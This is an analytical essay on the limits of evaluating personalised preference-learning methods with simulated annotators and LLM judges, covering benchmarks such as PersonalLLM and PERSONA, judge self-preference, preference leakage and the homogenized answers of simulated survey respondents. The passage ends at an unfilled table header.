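In a test with planted preferences, the designer decides what each user or group wants, generates choices accordingly, hides these preferences from the method and checks whether the method recovers them. Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with seven users who preferred long summaries and three who preferred short ones. Real data do not allow such a test, because nobody knows the true groups.

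The planted preferences can be more elaborate. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives each of 84 users a different pair of traits and has a language model make 100 choices in each user's role. If the method fails, the role-playing may be at fault. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating the choices without a language model. Its simulated people weigh three features in one of 125 ways and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning method also assumes. Failure on this test would therefore reveal a serious problem with the method, but success shows only that it works when its assumptions hold.

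The designer also decides how much a method can gain by personalising. Dong and colleagues compared P-SOUPS, a dataset with planted opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, with five real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 98% of pairs in P-SOUPS, compared with 27% of pairs in the human data. Personalised methods gained most on P-SOUPS, while all but one of the methods performed about equally on the human data. The planted users were also perfectly consistent, whereas Dong and colleagues think people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

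### A claim that needs no human data

Planted preferences are at their best when the claim is about what can be learned at all. A 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that pooled choices cannot reveal what the groups inside a population want. In the simplest case, a share π of annotators belongs to group 1, which picks response A with probability p₁, and the rest belong to group 2, which picks it with probability p₂. The pooled data reveal only

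share choosing A = π·p₁ + (1 − π)·p₂

A 50% share for A could come from two equal groups that pick A 90% and 10% of the time, or from a population that is indifferent, and more data would not distinguish the two cases.

To demonstrate the problem, the paper plants two groups that hold opposite preferences over five attributes. A pooled model learned to treat the attributes as almost irrelevant. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the population's average choices, but 0.06 to 0.07 on the choices within each group. When the experimenters varied how far apart the groups were, the ratio of the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

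A low error on pooled data does not guarantee a low error for each group. One counterexample is enough to prove this, so human data could not make the argument stronger. The experiment even depends on invented groups, because measuring the error within a group requires knowing who belongs to it. The simulation does not show how often real annotators are divided in this way.

Related proofs show which data would help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses can determine the average preference without determining what the disagreement means. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, such choices are not enough to identify hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users, if each user makes a finite number of choices, but rankings of three or more responses are enough. Suppose half of a population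 ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. If each person compares one pair, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because this population produces only two of the six possible orders, while people choosing at random produce all six.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the gap between a personalised reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. The limit falls to zero as the number of annotators grows, but not when that number is fixed, however many choices each annotator makes. Anyone collecting human data on a given budget therefore has reason to ask many people for a few choices each.

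### Ten averages

PersonalLLM makes a looser claim than these proofs do, that progress on its simulated users will carry over to personalisation in general. Whether it does depends on what those users can disagree about.

A standard reward model learns from many people's pooled choices, so each of the ten reward models is already a kind of average. These averages are also not independent, since six of the models come from two publishers, and two of those six are different sizes of the same Gemma model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges trained on related data can share errors, so adding more of them can add less information than the number of votes suggests.

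Reward models can disagree for reasons other than differences between people. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom". Scores can diverge even when the base models differ little. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial variation among ten reward models trained on the same data.

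One of PersonalLLM's ten reward models, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, was made for safety training and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Unless someone reverses its sign, a user with most of their weight on it prefers harmful answers. When Dong and colleagues treated eight reward models from PersonalLLM as eight users, one of them agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. They count this user as a minority viewpoint, but a cost model used without reversing its sign would look much the same.

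A defender of PersonalLLM can reply that a method has learned to personalise if it can work out from a few choices whether a user is a Love or a Freedom, wherever the difference came from. I think this answers complaints about where the disagreement comes from, but not complaints about its form.

### What weighted sums leave out

In the running example, no simulated user would choose answer C. The average of A's and B's scores is half a point above C's in every column, so whatever the weights, at least one of A and B beats C. Plenty of real people might still choose C because they want a bit of both. Similarly, if all ten reward models score one answer above another, every user that PersonalLLM can generate prefers that answer.

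A user's weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt, so no user in the benchmark can favor one reward model on cooking and another on politics. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies a related problem within a single person, whose priorities may be inseparable, meaning that how much one consideration counts depends on another. It proves that models that add up separate considerations leave no trace of the most strongly inseparable priorities.

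These limits can favour some methods over others. Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, assumes that each user's taste is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, which is how PersonalLLM makes its users. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and builds the structure its method relies on into the users' preferences before testing on PersonalLLM's scores. LoRe's assumption may still be a good one, but the reason to believe it comes from Bose and colleagues' tests on two sets of real people's choices, where LoRe also came first.

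### Three different claims

A good result on a test bed like this can support three claims of very different strength: that an algorithm works as specified, that it beats another under stated assumptions, and that it serves real people.

Artificial users are well suited to checking that an algorithm works as specified, and failures are especially informative. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, two methods could not learn the planted preferences in P-SOUPS, and more training data did not help. If a method can't learn the preferences of perfectly consistent users who want opposite things, researchers don't need a human study to know it has a problem. However, one of the two methods, group preference optimisation, adapted best to new users on PersonalLLM, so its failure was specific to one kind of disagreement.

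A claim that one algorithm beats another holds only under the conditions of the test, and the users are only one of those conditions. Bose and colleagues trained a thin layer on top of a fixed reward model and found that, on PersonalLLM with α = 0.001, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices and a pooled model 86.4%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also used α = 0.001 but retrained a whole small language model, and the pooled model did better, with 90.4% against LoRe's 89.0%.

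A higher score may not even come from personalisation. Zollo and colleagues gave a small chatbot examples of each user's favourite answers, and its scores rose. But its scores also rose when the examples were the user's least favourite answers, falsely labelled as favourites. All eight models in the dataset were stronger than the chatbot, so any example gave it a good answer to copy.

Tests on simulated annotators give the least support to the claim that a method serves real people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* warns that benchmarks with synthetic users may overestimate what systems can do, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest by how much. They tested the same methods on PersonalLLM's simulated users and on PRISM's real ones. These methods included their own, VRF, which tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of each user's taste.

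| Method | Choices predicted on PersonalLLM (α = 0.001) | Choices predicted on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |
| Pooled model | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| Model without preference training | 58.8% | 54.8% |

The best method and the two worst are the same in both columns, which gives some support for using PersonalLLM to choose between methods. The methods in the middle are too close together on PRISM to rank with confidence.

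A pooled model cannot tell users apart, yet it does surprisingly well on users meant to be very diverse. The choice of test pairs probably explains much of this. Bose and colleagues paired each user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and reward models that give different answers the top score can still give the same answer a low score. Zollo and colleagues had collected eight strong answers to avoid such easy comparisons, and this pairing brings them back.

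VRF's improvement was much smaller for real people than for simulated ones. It removed about half of the pooled model's errors on PersonalLLM, but only about 4% on PRISM. Some of the errors on PRISM must come from people's own inconsistency, which no method can predict, so the 4% figure somewhat understates how well VRF works.

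## The case that such tests are circular

A lead that is large on simulated users and small on real ones, like VRF's, does not surprise the critics of these tests. They argue that a test on simulated annotators takes for granted the very thing it needs to show. The argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of the test is to find out which method better serves real people who want different things.
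2. A method does well in the test when a language model, acting as a persona, prefers its responses.
3. The model's choices reveal which method better serves real people only if they resemble the choices of the people the personas stand for.
4. Nothing in the test checks that resemblance.

Therefore, a high score does not show that a method serves real people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Zollo and colleagues reject the first, because they want a hard test of algorithms and make no claim about people. Dubois and colleagues, who built AlpacaFarm, reject the third. They hold that a simulator can get many individual choices wrong and still rank the methods correctly. Castricato and colleagues reject the fourth, because they compared their simulated annotators with people.

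A method with a high score may still serve people very well, but the score is not evidence that it does.

Researchers can forget that simulated preferences are not human preferences. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 2,000 answers, each in the role of one of 14 personas, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. They then trained a small program to predict these scores from the ratings of ten LLM judges. Their diagram labels the persona's score "True Preference Score". The program explained 58% of the variation in these scores, which the paper describes as variance in human preferences. The paper also discusses which qualities humans value most, although every score came from a language model.

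### Why PERSONA used one model for everything

Castricato and colleagues sensibly wanted their test bed, PERSONA, to have open-ended questions and users with individual quirks. The usual alternative was opinion polls, whose multiple-choice questions are nothing like an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Each of PERSONA's 1,586 personas starts from records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The researchers added personality scores, values and mannerisms, and GPT-4 filled in the rest and removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent.

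The questions are 3,868 opening prompts from PRISM that GPT-4 classed as controversial. Castricato and colleagues paired them with personas at random. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a method could look personalised just by learning which groups ask about which topics.

Castricato and colleagues also needed responses that the personas could disagree about. Researchers normally sample several answers from a model and have annotators rank them, but the team thought preference training had made the strong models' answers too uniform for this. So they had GPT-4 answer each question without seeing the persona's profile, and treated this as the answer for a "representative" user. GPT-4 then received the profile and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred response. It contains 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total.

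They gave two reasons for using GPT-4 throughout, both valid for comparing algorithms. If a strong model had written one response and a weak model the other, a persona might have picked the better response for its quality rather than its fit. And when the model that produced the training preferences also grades the results, every researcher who uses the test bed works with the same preferences in training and in testing.

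Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite, so they labeled the pairs without having any annotator, human or simulated, choose between the two responses. When they had a role-playing model judge the pairs, it agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

This figure mostly measures GPT-4's agreement with itself. GPT-4 had tailored one response to a profile, and a judge with the same profile in its instructions picked out the tailored one. A low figure would have been alarming, because it would have meant that the rewriting had failed. A high one shows that the labels fit the model's own reading of the profiles. (If the rate holds for the whole dataset, the judge would still reverse about 12,700 of the labels.)

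The assumption also settles in advance whether users want tailored answers, which a test of personalisation should leave open. Suppose GPT-4 rewrites the answer about banning cars for Maureen, the invented retired bus driver, and mentions her knee and her years on the buses. A real Maureen might like that, or she might find it patronising or a little creepy and want the same facts as everyone else. In all 317,200 of PERSONA's pairs, the persona prefers the tailored response, so a method can't be penalised for tailoring too much unless the judge at the end objects.

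At the end, the judge decides whether a response still needs revising to be subtly personalised. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5% of the time. If the pass rate measured satisfaction, a chatbot with no information about its users would fail to satisfy them about 95% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how many people use chatbots. The pass rate more plausibly measures whether the response shows signs of the profile.

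The results count against the simple suspicion that a GPT-4 judge just gives higher scores to OpenAI's models. When each model had up to 16 attempts, Meta's Llama 3 70B overtook every OpenAI model in the comparison.

### Eighty people playing twenty characters

Castricato and colleagues reject the fourth premise because of their human study. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and gave each one of 20 personas, with instructions on how to imitate it. Each participant answered 10 questions in character. Four people played each persona, and the majority answer among three of them counted as the human answer, with the fourth person as a spare. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the human answers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is good agreement for a task like this.

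The kappa in this study measures agreement between two readers of the same profile. Suppose a student in Leeds is playing Maureen, a retired bus driver in Ohio. The student and GPT-4 are both given a profile saying she dislikes lectures, and both pick the shorter response. They agree because that line is easy to interpret. Neither choice is checked against what retired bus drivers in Ohio choose when they ask the question themselves. If most of them preferred the longer response, with its four balanced paragraphs, the kappa would be just as high.

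A shared mistake counts as a success in this design. If the student and GPT-4 have the same stereotype of a working-class pensioner, it raises the agreement between them.

The response pairs made agreement even easier. They came from the same rewriting procedure as the dataset, so one response in each pair had been fitted to the profile. To match GPT-4, a participant mostly had to identify that response.

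Critics doubt that simulated annotators choose as real people would, and testing this requires people who have the traits in the profiles. A researcher could, for example, recruit retired bus drivers, write down their profiles, let them choose for themselves, and compare their choices with those the model makes from the profiles. Castricato and colleagues' study is still useful because it would have exposed a model that misreads profiles or falls out of character. They concede that their simulated feedback may not perfectly mimic real preferences.

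There is some evidence that a model can fail to predict what real users like even when it is well informed about them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) concerns personalised "deep research" tools, which search the literature and write reports for a particular user. Four LLM judges were given information about each user, definitions of what to look for and six worked examples, and had to predict whether the user liked parts of the tool's output. The test included two liked outputs for each disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two times out of three. None of the judges beat this sort of baseline.

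### How an accurate reader can still rank methods wrongly

Even if the critics are wrong about stereotypes and a simulated annotator never misreads a profile, the test can still rank methods wrongly if profiles determine more of a simulated annotator's choices than of a person's.

In a hypothetical comparison, method A uses the user's profile and method B ignores it. Some choices depend on something in the profile. For example, when Maureen asks about banning cars, her bad knee affects which answer she prefers. Other choices depend on things no profile would mention, such as her reason for preferring one of two cake recipes.

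| | Method A is right | Method B is right |
|---|---|---|
| The profile settles the choice | 95% | 50% |
| The profile does not settle it | 62% | 70% |

A does worse than B in the second row because it uses the profile where the profile is irrelevant, by offering Maureen a cake she can make sitting down.

Now suppose the profile determines 90% of the choices in the simulation but only 10% among real people. In the simulation, A is right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 62% = 91.7% of cases, and B in 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 52%. Among real people, A is right in 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 62% = 65.3% of cases, and B in 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 70% = 68%. A therefore leads by almost 40 percentage points in the simulation but trails by about 3 among real people.

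The simulated annotator makes no mistakes in this example. Each method's accuracy on each sort of choice is the same in both populations, and only the mix of choices differs. But when a simulated annotator relies on its profile, the results are biased towards any method that does the same, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

The example has been set up to produce a reversal, of course. With these accuracies, A and B tie when the profile settles a share s of the choices such that

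0.95s + 0.62(1 − s) = 0.50s + 0.70(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.08 / 0.53, or about 15%. If profiles settle more of people's choices than that, A really is the better method and the simulation merely exaggerates its lead. Reversals need not be common either: in Kirk and colleagues' matched experiment, simulated users got the overall order of the models right.

Still, the share is probably higher in simulation, because a simulated annotator has only the profile and the model's general habits to go on, whereas a person also has a mood, a purpose and a history with the subject. Benchmark designers raise the share further. In PERSONA, GPT-4 removes the uncontroversial questions and fits one response in each pair to the profile, and Singh and colleagues added a line to the profile whenever it left a choice open. How large the share is among people is a factual question that running the simulation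 again cannot answer.

### Giving each job to a different model

PERSONA is easy to criticise as circular because it used one model for every job. Using different models to write the responses, label them and grade the results might stop the judge from favouring its own work, although this has proved hard to do. Even if it succeeded, it would not provide any evidence about people.

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own text above other text that people find equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested three models, and all three could tell their own text from other text more often than chance. When the researchers trained a model further to make it better or worse at recognising its own text, its self-preference rose or fell with that ability.

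Later work found that much of the apparent self-preference arises because some questions are hard for the judge. A model tends to answer such questions badly, and it also judges all answers to them less accurately, including other models' answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's equally poor answer, and had the judge vote again. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On one set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of the vote on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the original effect remained after this correction.

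More of the effect remained on tasks without a single right answer. The correction removed about 99% of it on a set of mathematics problems but only 79% on general instructions, and choosing between chatbot answers is much more like the general instructions. For those, Roytburg and colleagues used three other language models to label which answer was worse, and they acknowledge that these labels may also be biased.

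A model acting as judge can also favour answers from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Each pair of answers was shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own text. On average, an answer's support was 6.7 percentage points higher from the judge in its own family than from the other three. That difference is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a well-known leaderboard, so a bias of this size could change their order.

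Simply comparing the scores a judge gives its own family's answers with those it gives other answers is misleading. It makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four and Yi the worst. After correcting for answer quality, both show a bias of 7.6 points. The effect also remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for blind verdicts from human annotators. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, since the judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token.

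### Preference leakage

The judge's preferences can also enter a benchmark for preference-learning methods through the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a method trains on data written by a model related to the judge.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, so that every copy, or student, had one of the three as its teacher. The teachers then acted as judges and compared the students in pairs. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the excess generosity of judge i towards its own student is

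(WR(i, i) − average) / average, where the average is of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j)

The preference leakage score is based on the win rate each judge gives its own student. For each judge, it compares that rate with the average of the two judges' win rates for the same student and calculates the percentage by which it is higher. The score is the mean of the two percentages. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

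For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the small model was Mistral 7B. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so leakage is common but not universal. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
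| The author had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Distance clearly helps, but the way a method learns also matters. The 23.6% comes from students that imitated whole answers. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only labelled which of two answers was better and the student learned from those labels with DPO. Most of the methods in this debate learn from labelled pairs, so the lower figure is the fairer one to cite against them.

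The judges were not much better than chance at recognising their own students' text, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the leakage comes largely from style. It was greatest on subjective questions and smallest on mathematical ones.

In a persona benchmark, the labels can leak the labeling model's assumptions about what each persona wants, which are more specific than its manner. The labels are supposed to carry these assumptions, because learning them is the task. If GPT-4 labels the pairs as if Maureen likes bluntness, the method learns to be blunt with her, and another judge will reward this if it makes the same assumption. Changing the judge therefore helps only if the new judge would simulate Maureen differently.

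### Judges who make the same mistakes

Different companies' models may well simulate the same annotator in much the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, its measure counts only the overlap beyond chance.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble each other. But the relation persisted for every judge after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the same questions in multiple-choice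 form, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A comparison of 130 models found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. These are correlations on questions with right answers, and nobody has yet shown that similarity causes model judges' favouritism. But the trend gives reason to doubt that better models will be more independent judges.

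A panel of judges has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding judges soon stops helping. However many there are, the formula never gives more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

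Castricato and colleagues were reassured that GPT-4, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models largely agreed when they played the same personas. Such agreement is weak support. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and tended to be wrong on the same cases. Even if the four models were independent, they would all be working from the same profile of each persona.

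### What happened in search

Researchers who evaluate search engines have already had this argument, with better data. TREC is a long-running evaluation series in which teams submit search systems and human assessors grade the results. In 2024 its organisers also graded the results with Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to assess relevance. The human and Umbrela grades produced rankings of 75 systems with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and some of the researchers involved concluded that Umbrela could replace the assessors.

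Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. Among the 20 best systems, the rank correlation (tau) between Umbrela's ranking and the human assessors' ranking was only 0.51. Clarke's team had submitted a system designed to expose the problem, which collected results from 15 other systems and ranked them by GPT-4o's grades. Umbrela ranked this system 5th, and the human assessors ranked it 28th.

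Clarke and Dietz then simulated everybody doing something similar, by using Umbrela's grades to reorder each submitted system's results. This generally improved the systems, according to the human assessors. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 on the assessors' grades. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that Umbrela and the assessors ordered seven of the ten pairs differently.

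This is an extreme case because the same grades were used to reorder the results and then to score them. The human grades also covered only 27 queries, and the ordering of five systems changes easily. Still, the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is too large to attribute to noise.

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how a whole field could end up with circular tests without anyone cheating. Researchers check an LLM judge against people and find that they agree. Developers then notice that the judge's signal improves their systems, and build it in. The systems on the leaderboard now all share that signal, and they differ from the systems researchers used to check the judge. As a result, the leaderboard rewards systems that agree with the judge. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword method, and then finding that BM25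 gets a perfect score.

The usual precautions are to reserve one family of models for judging, or to have several models vote and exclude any related to the system under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends both but warns that different families train on much the same text. Dietz has since become more pessimistic, because developers can build into a system anything that evaluators can build into a judge, so a system can learn to satisfy a panel as well as a single model. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes using a small judge for each topic, which cannot work as a general search engine. It warns that any developer who builds one of these judges into a system has still trained on the test. Human judgment is harder to incorporate because developers cannot make a human assessor part of a system.

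Dietz fears that search developers will come to use the evaluation's judge in their own systems. Personalised benchmarks have this problem from the start. In PERSONA, every method that uses the training data picks up the judge's preferences, even if its developer never chose to use the judge.

The search results also weaken the defence that a simulator only has to rank methods correctly. AlpacaFarm's rankings matched people's for the methods of 2023, before anyone had spent years developing methods on simulated annotators. Dietz and colleagues point out that such a check covers old systems, while the purpose of a benchmark is to identify new ones. If developers keep only the methods that do well in simulation, those methods will increasingly be ones that suit the simulator.

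But search also provides some evidence for the other side, because people judged that reordering results with Umbrela did help. Imitating a decent judge improves a method up to a point, and the participants who preferred FSPO's answers suggest that the same is true of personalisation. However, the simulated score keeps rising after that point, so it can't be used to tell when the method has passed it.

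### Every proxy is imperfect

A defender of simulated tests can reply that human ratings are proxies too. Crowdworkers are not the public, and what someone likes in a half-hour session may not be what serves them over a year. People also make up preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Human tests can be circular in the same way. If the same few crowdworkers label the training data and grade the results, a method can do well by learning those workers' tastes.

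All of this is true, so it is unreasonable to demand a perfect standard. But the crowdworkers' preferences at least belong to real people, and imperfection was never the main complaint. Once researchers have compared a simulated annotator's choices with those of the people it stands for, its errors are an ordinary measurement problem. PERSONA's 96% and its role-playing participants do not amount to such a comparison.

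Simulated annotators are adequate for many uses. When the claim is only that a method can recover preferences that someone has planted, the model's judgements are correct by definition. Relying on a model also does little harm where anyone can check the verdict, such as whether a recipe for a user with a nut allergy contains nuts. A developer choosing between two learning rates for the same method can usually rely on a simulated judge as well, since a bias towards the profile will affect both versions about equally. And a model can label any amount of training data if people who did not take part in the training judge the result, as Singh and colleagues' participants did.

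Relying on a simulated judge is riskier when the methods being compared differ in how much they use the information the judge uses. This is always true when a personalised method is compared with a pooled one, because the judge's instructions contain the user's profile and only the personalised method has access to information about the user.

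## Do simulated annotators differ from one another as people do?

Surveys record both respondents' characteristics and their answers, so they can show how far a profile determines what a person answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas for 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, each from 31 recorded facts such as country, age, income and attachment to tradition. They then had language models answer 15 of the survey's attitude questions as these personas. The 31 facts accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, compared with 70% in the answers simulated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% in those simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

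These percentages describe survey opinions, so they do not apply directly to choices between chatbot answers. But they are in the direction the critics expected. If profiles determine too much of the simulated annotators' answers, the annotators will be more alike than the people they represent, which is called homogenization.

Simulated annotators can resemble people in the spread, correlation or stability of their answers, and a check for one can miss the others. Spread is how widely answers to a single question vary from person to person. Correlation is how well a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to another. Stability is how reliably a person gives the same answer when asked again.

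### Silicon samples

This research has mostly examined the spread of answers across a group. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of respondents to American election surveys and found that its answers reproduced the distribution of opinion, a method they called silicon sampling. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Argyle's team compared whole distributions and did not check individual answers.

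*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes rerunning 14 studies with GPT-3.5 as the participant. Six could not be analysed as planned because the model gave nearly the same answer every time to questions on which people differ, as if one answer were correct. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson reported in 2025 that language models make members of the same identity group too alike.

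Simulated annotators can match the average answer of real people while varying too little among themselves. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng, He and Trotta (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer as Europeans of a given sex, birth year and country. On whether governments should reduce income differences, the simulated women's average was close to that of real women, but their answers hardly differed from one another. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that, on abortion, more than 95% of real respondents agreed with one another in 40% of the American subgroups studied. When GPT-4 or a large Llama model played the respondents, agreement was that high in 80% of the subgroups.

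### Too little spread, and in the wrong place

Recent results are similar but less consistent. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and found that the simulated answers varied too little throughout. On eight questions, seven of them about ethics, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Zollo and colleagues' finding that personas mostly share a favourite answer is also about variation.

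Suchecki and Florès show that the total can mislead. They split the variance of the answers into a part that the profile predicts and a part that it does not, with the total variance among people set to 1:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predicted from the profile | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

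Gemini's total variation is not far below the human total, so it would nearly pass a check that measured only total variation. But most of Gemini's variation is between profiles, while most human variation is among people with the same profile. On some questions, the simulated respondents disagreed more than people do. When both models were asked whether children should learn obedience, the variation between profiles alone was 1.2 times the total variation among people.

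Part of the unpredicted variation among people is noise, from misread questions or a passing mood. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much noise it would take to explain the difference between people and GPT-5-mini. For a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers would have to be noise, which is hard to believe.

### Why correlation matters to a method that learns from a few choices

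Suppose half of a group prefers the blunter of two answers about car bans, and half prefers the quicker of two cake recipes. Let c be the share who prefer both the blunt answer and the quick recipe. Because each choice splits 50–50, the share who prefer neither is also c. The correlation between the two choices is then

r = (c − 1/4) / (1/4) = 4c − 1

Someone who guesses the recipe from the answer, by assuming that blunt goes with quick, is right for a share 2c of the group. That gives

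chance of a correct guess = (1 + r) / 2

The guess is right 60% of the time at r = 0.2 and 90% of the time at r = 0.8. The spread is the same in both cases because the annotators still split 50–50 on every question.

A few-shot method such as FSPO makes guesses of this kind from several past choices. Suppose that all the correlations come from one underlying taste, and that each choice agrees with this taste with probability q. Then r = (2q − 1)², so q is 72% when r is 0.2 and 95% when r is 0.8. The best possible guesser goes with the majority of the past choices it has seen:

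| Past choices seen | Correct guesses at r = 0.2 | Correct guesses at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 60% | 90% |
| Eight | 68% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 95% |

A pooled method stays at 50% in both populations, so with eight examples the personalised method leads by 18 points in one and by 45 in the other, although neither method has changed.

High correlation can also hide differences between personalised methods. If one taste explains nearly all the variation among simulated annotators, a method that reduces each user to a single number does as well as one that tracks a dozen separate tastes. The second method might work much better for real people, but the test wouldn't show that.

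### Opinions that hang together too well

Suchecki and Florès measured correlation through the effective number of dimensions, which is roughly how many separate things one would need to know about people to reconstruct their answers. For n questions it equals

n / (1 + (n − 1)·m)

where m is the average squared correlation between two different questions. It is n if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. For the 15 questions it was 9.7 among people, 5.0 with Gemini and 5.3 with GPT-5-mini. Working backwards, the typical correlation was about 0.20 among people and between 0.36 and 0.38 in the simulations. For two evenly split yes/no questions, that would raise the success of a guess from 60% to about 68%.

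Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found larger gaps in American political surveys. They used an online study of 622 people about subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care; answers from 856 respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey; and ratings of federal spending by 1,284 people. Each simulated respondent had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real one. The table gives the simulated value divided by the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match.

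| | Qwen3.8-27B, three surveys | Gemma-4-26B, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
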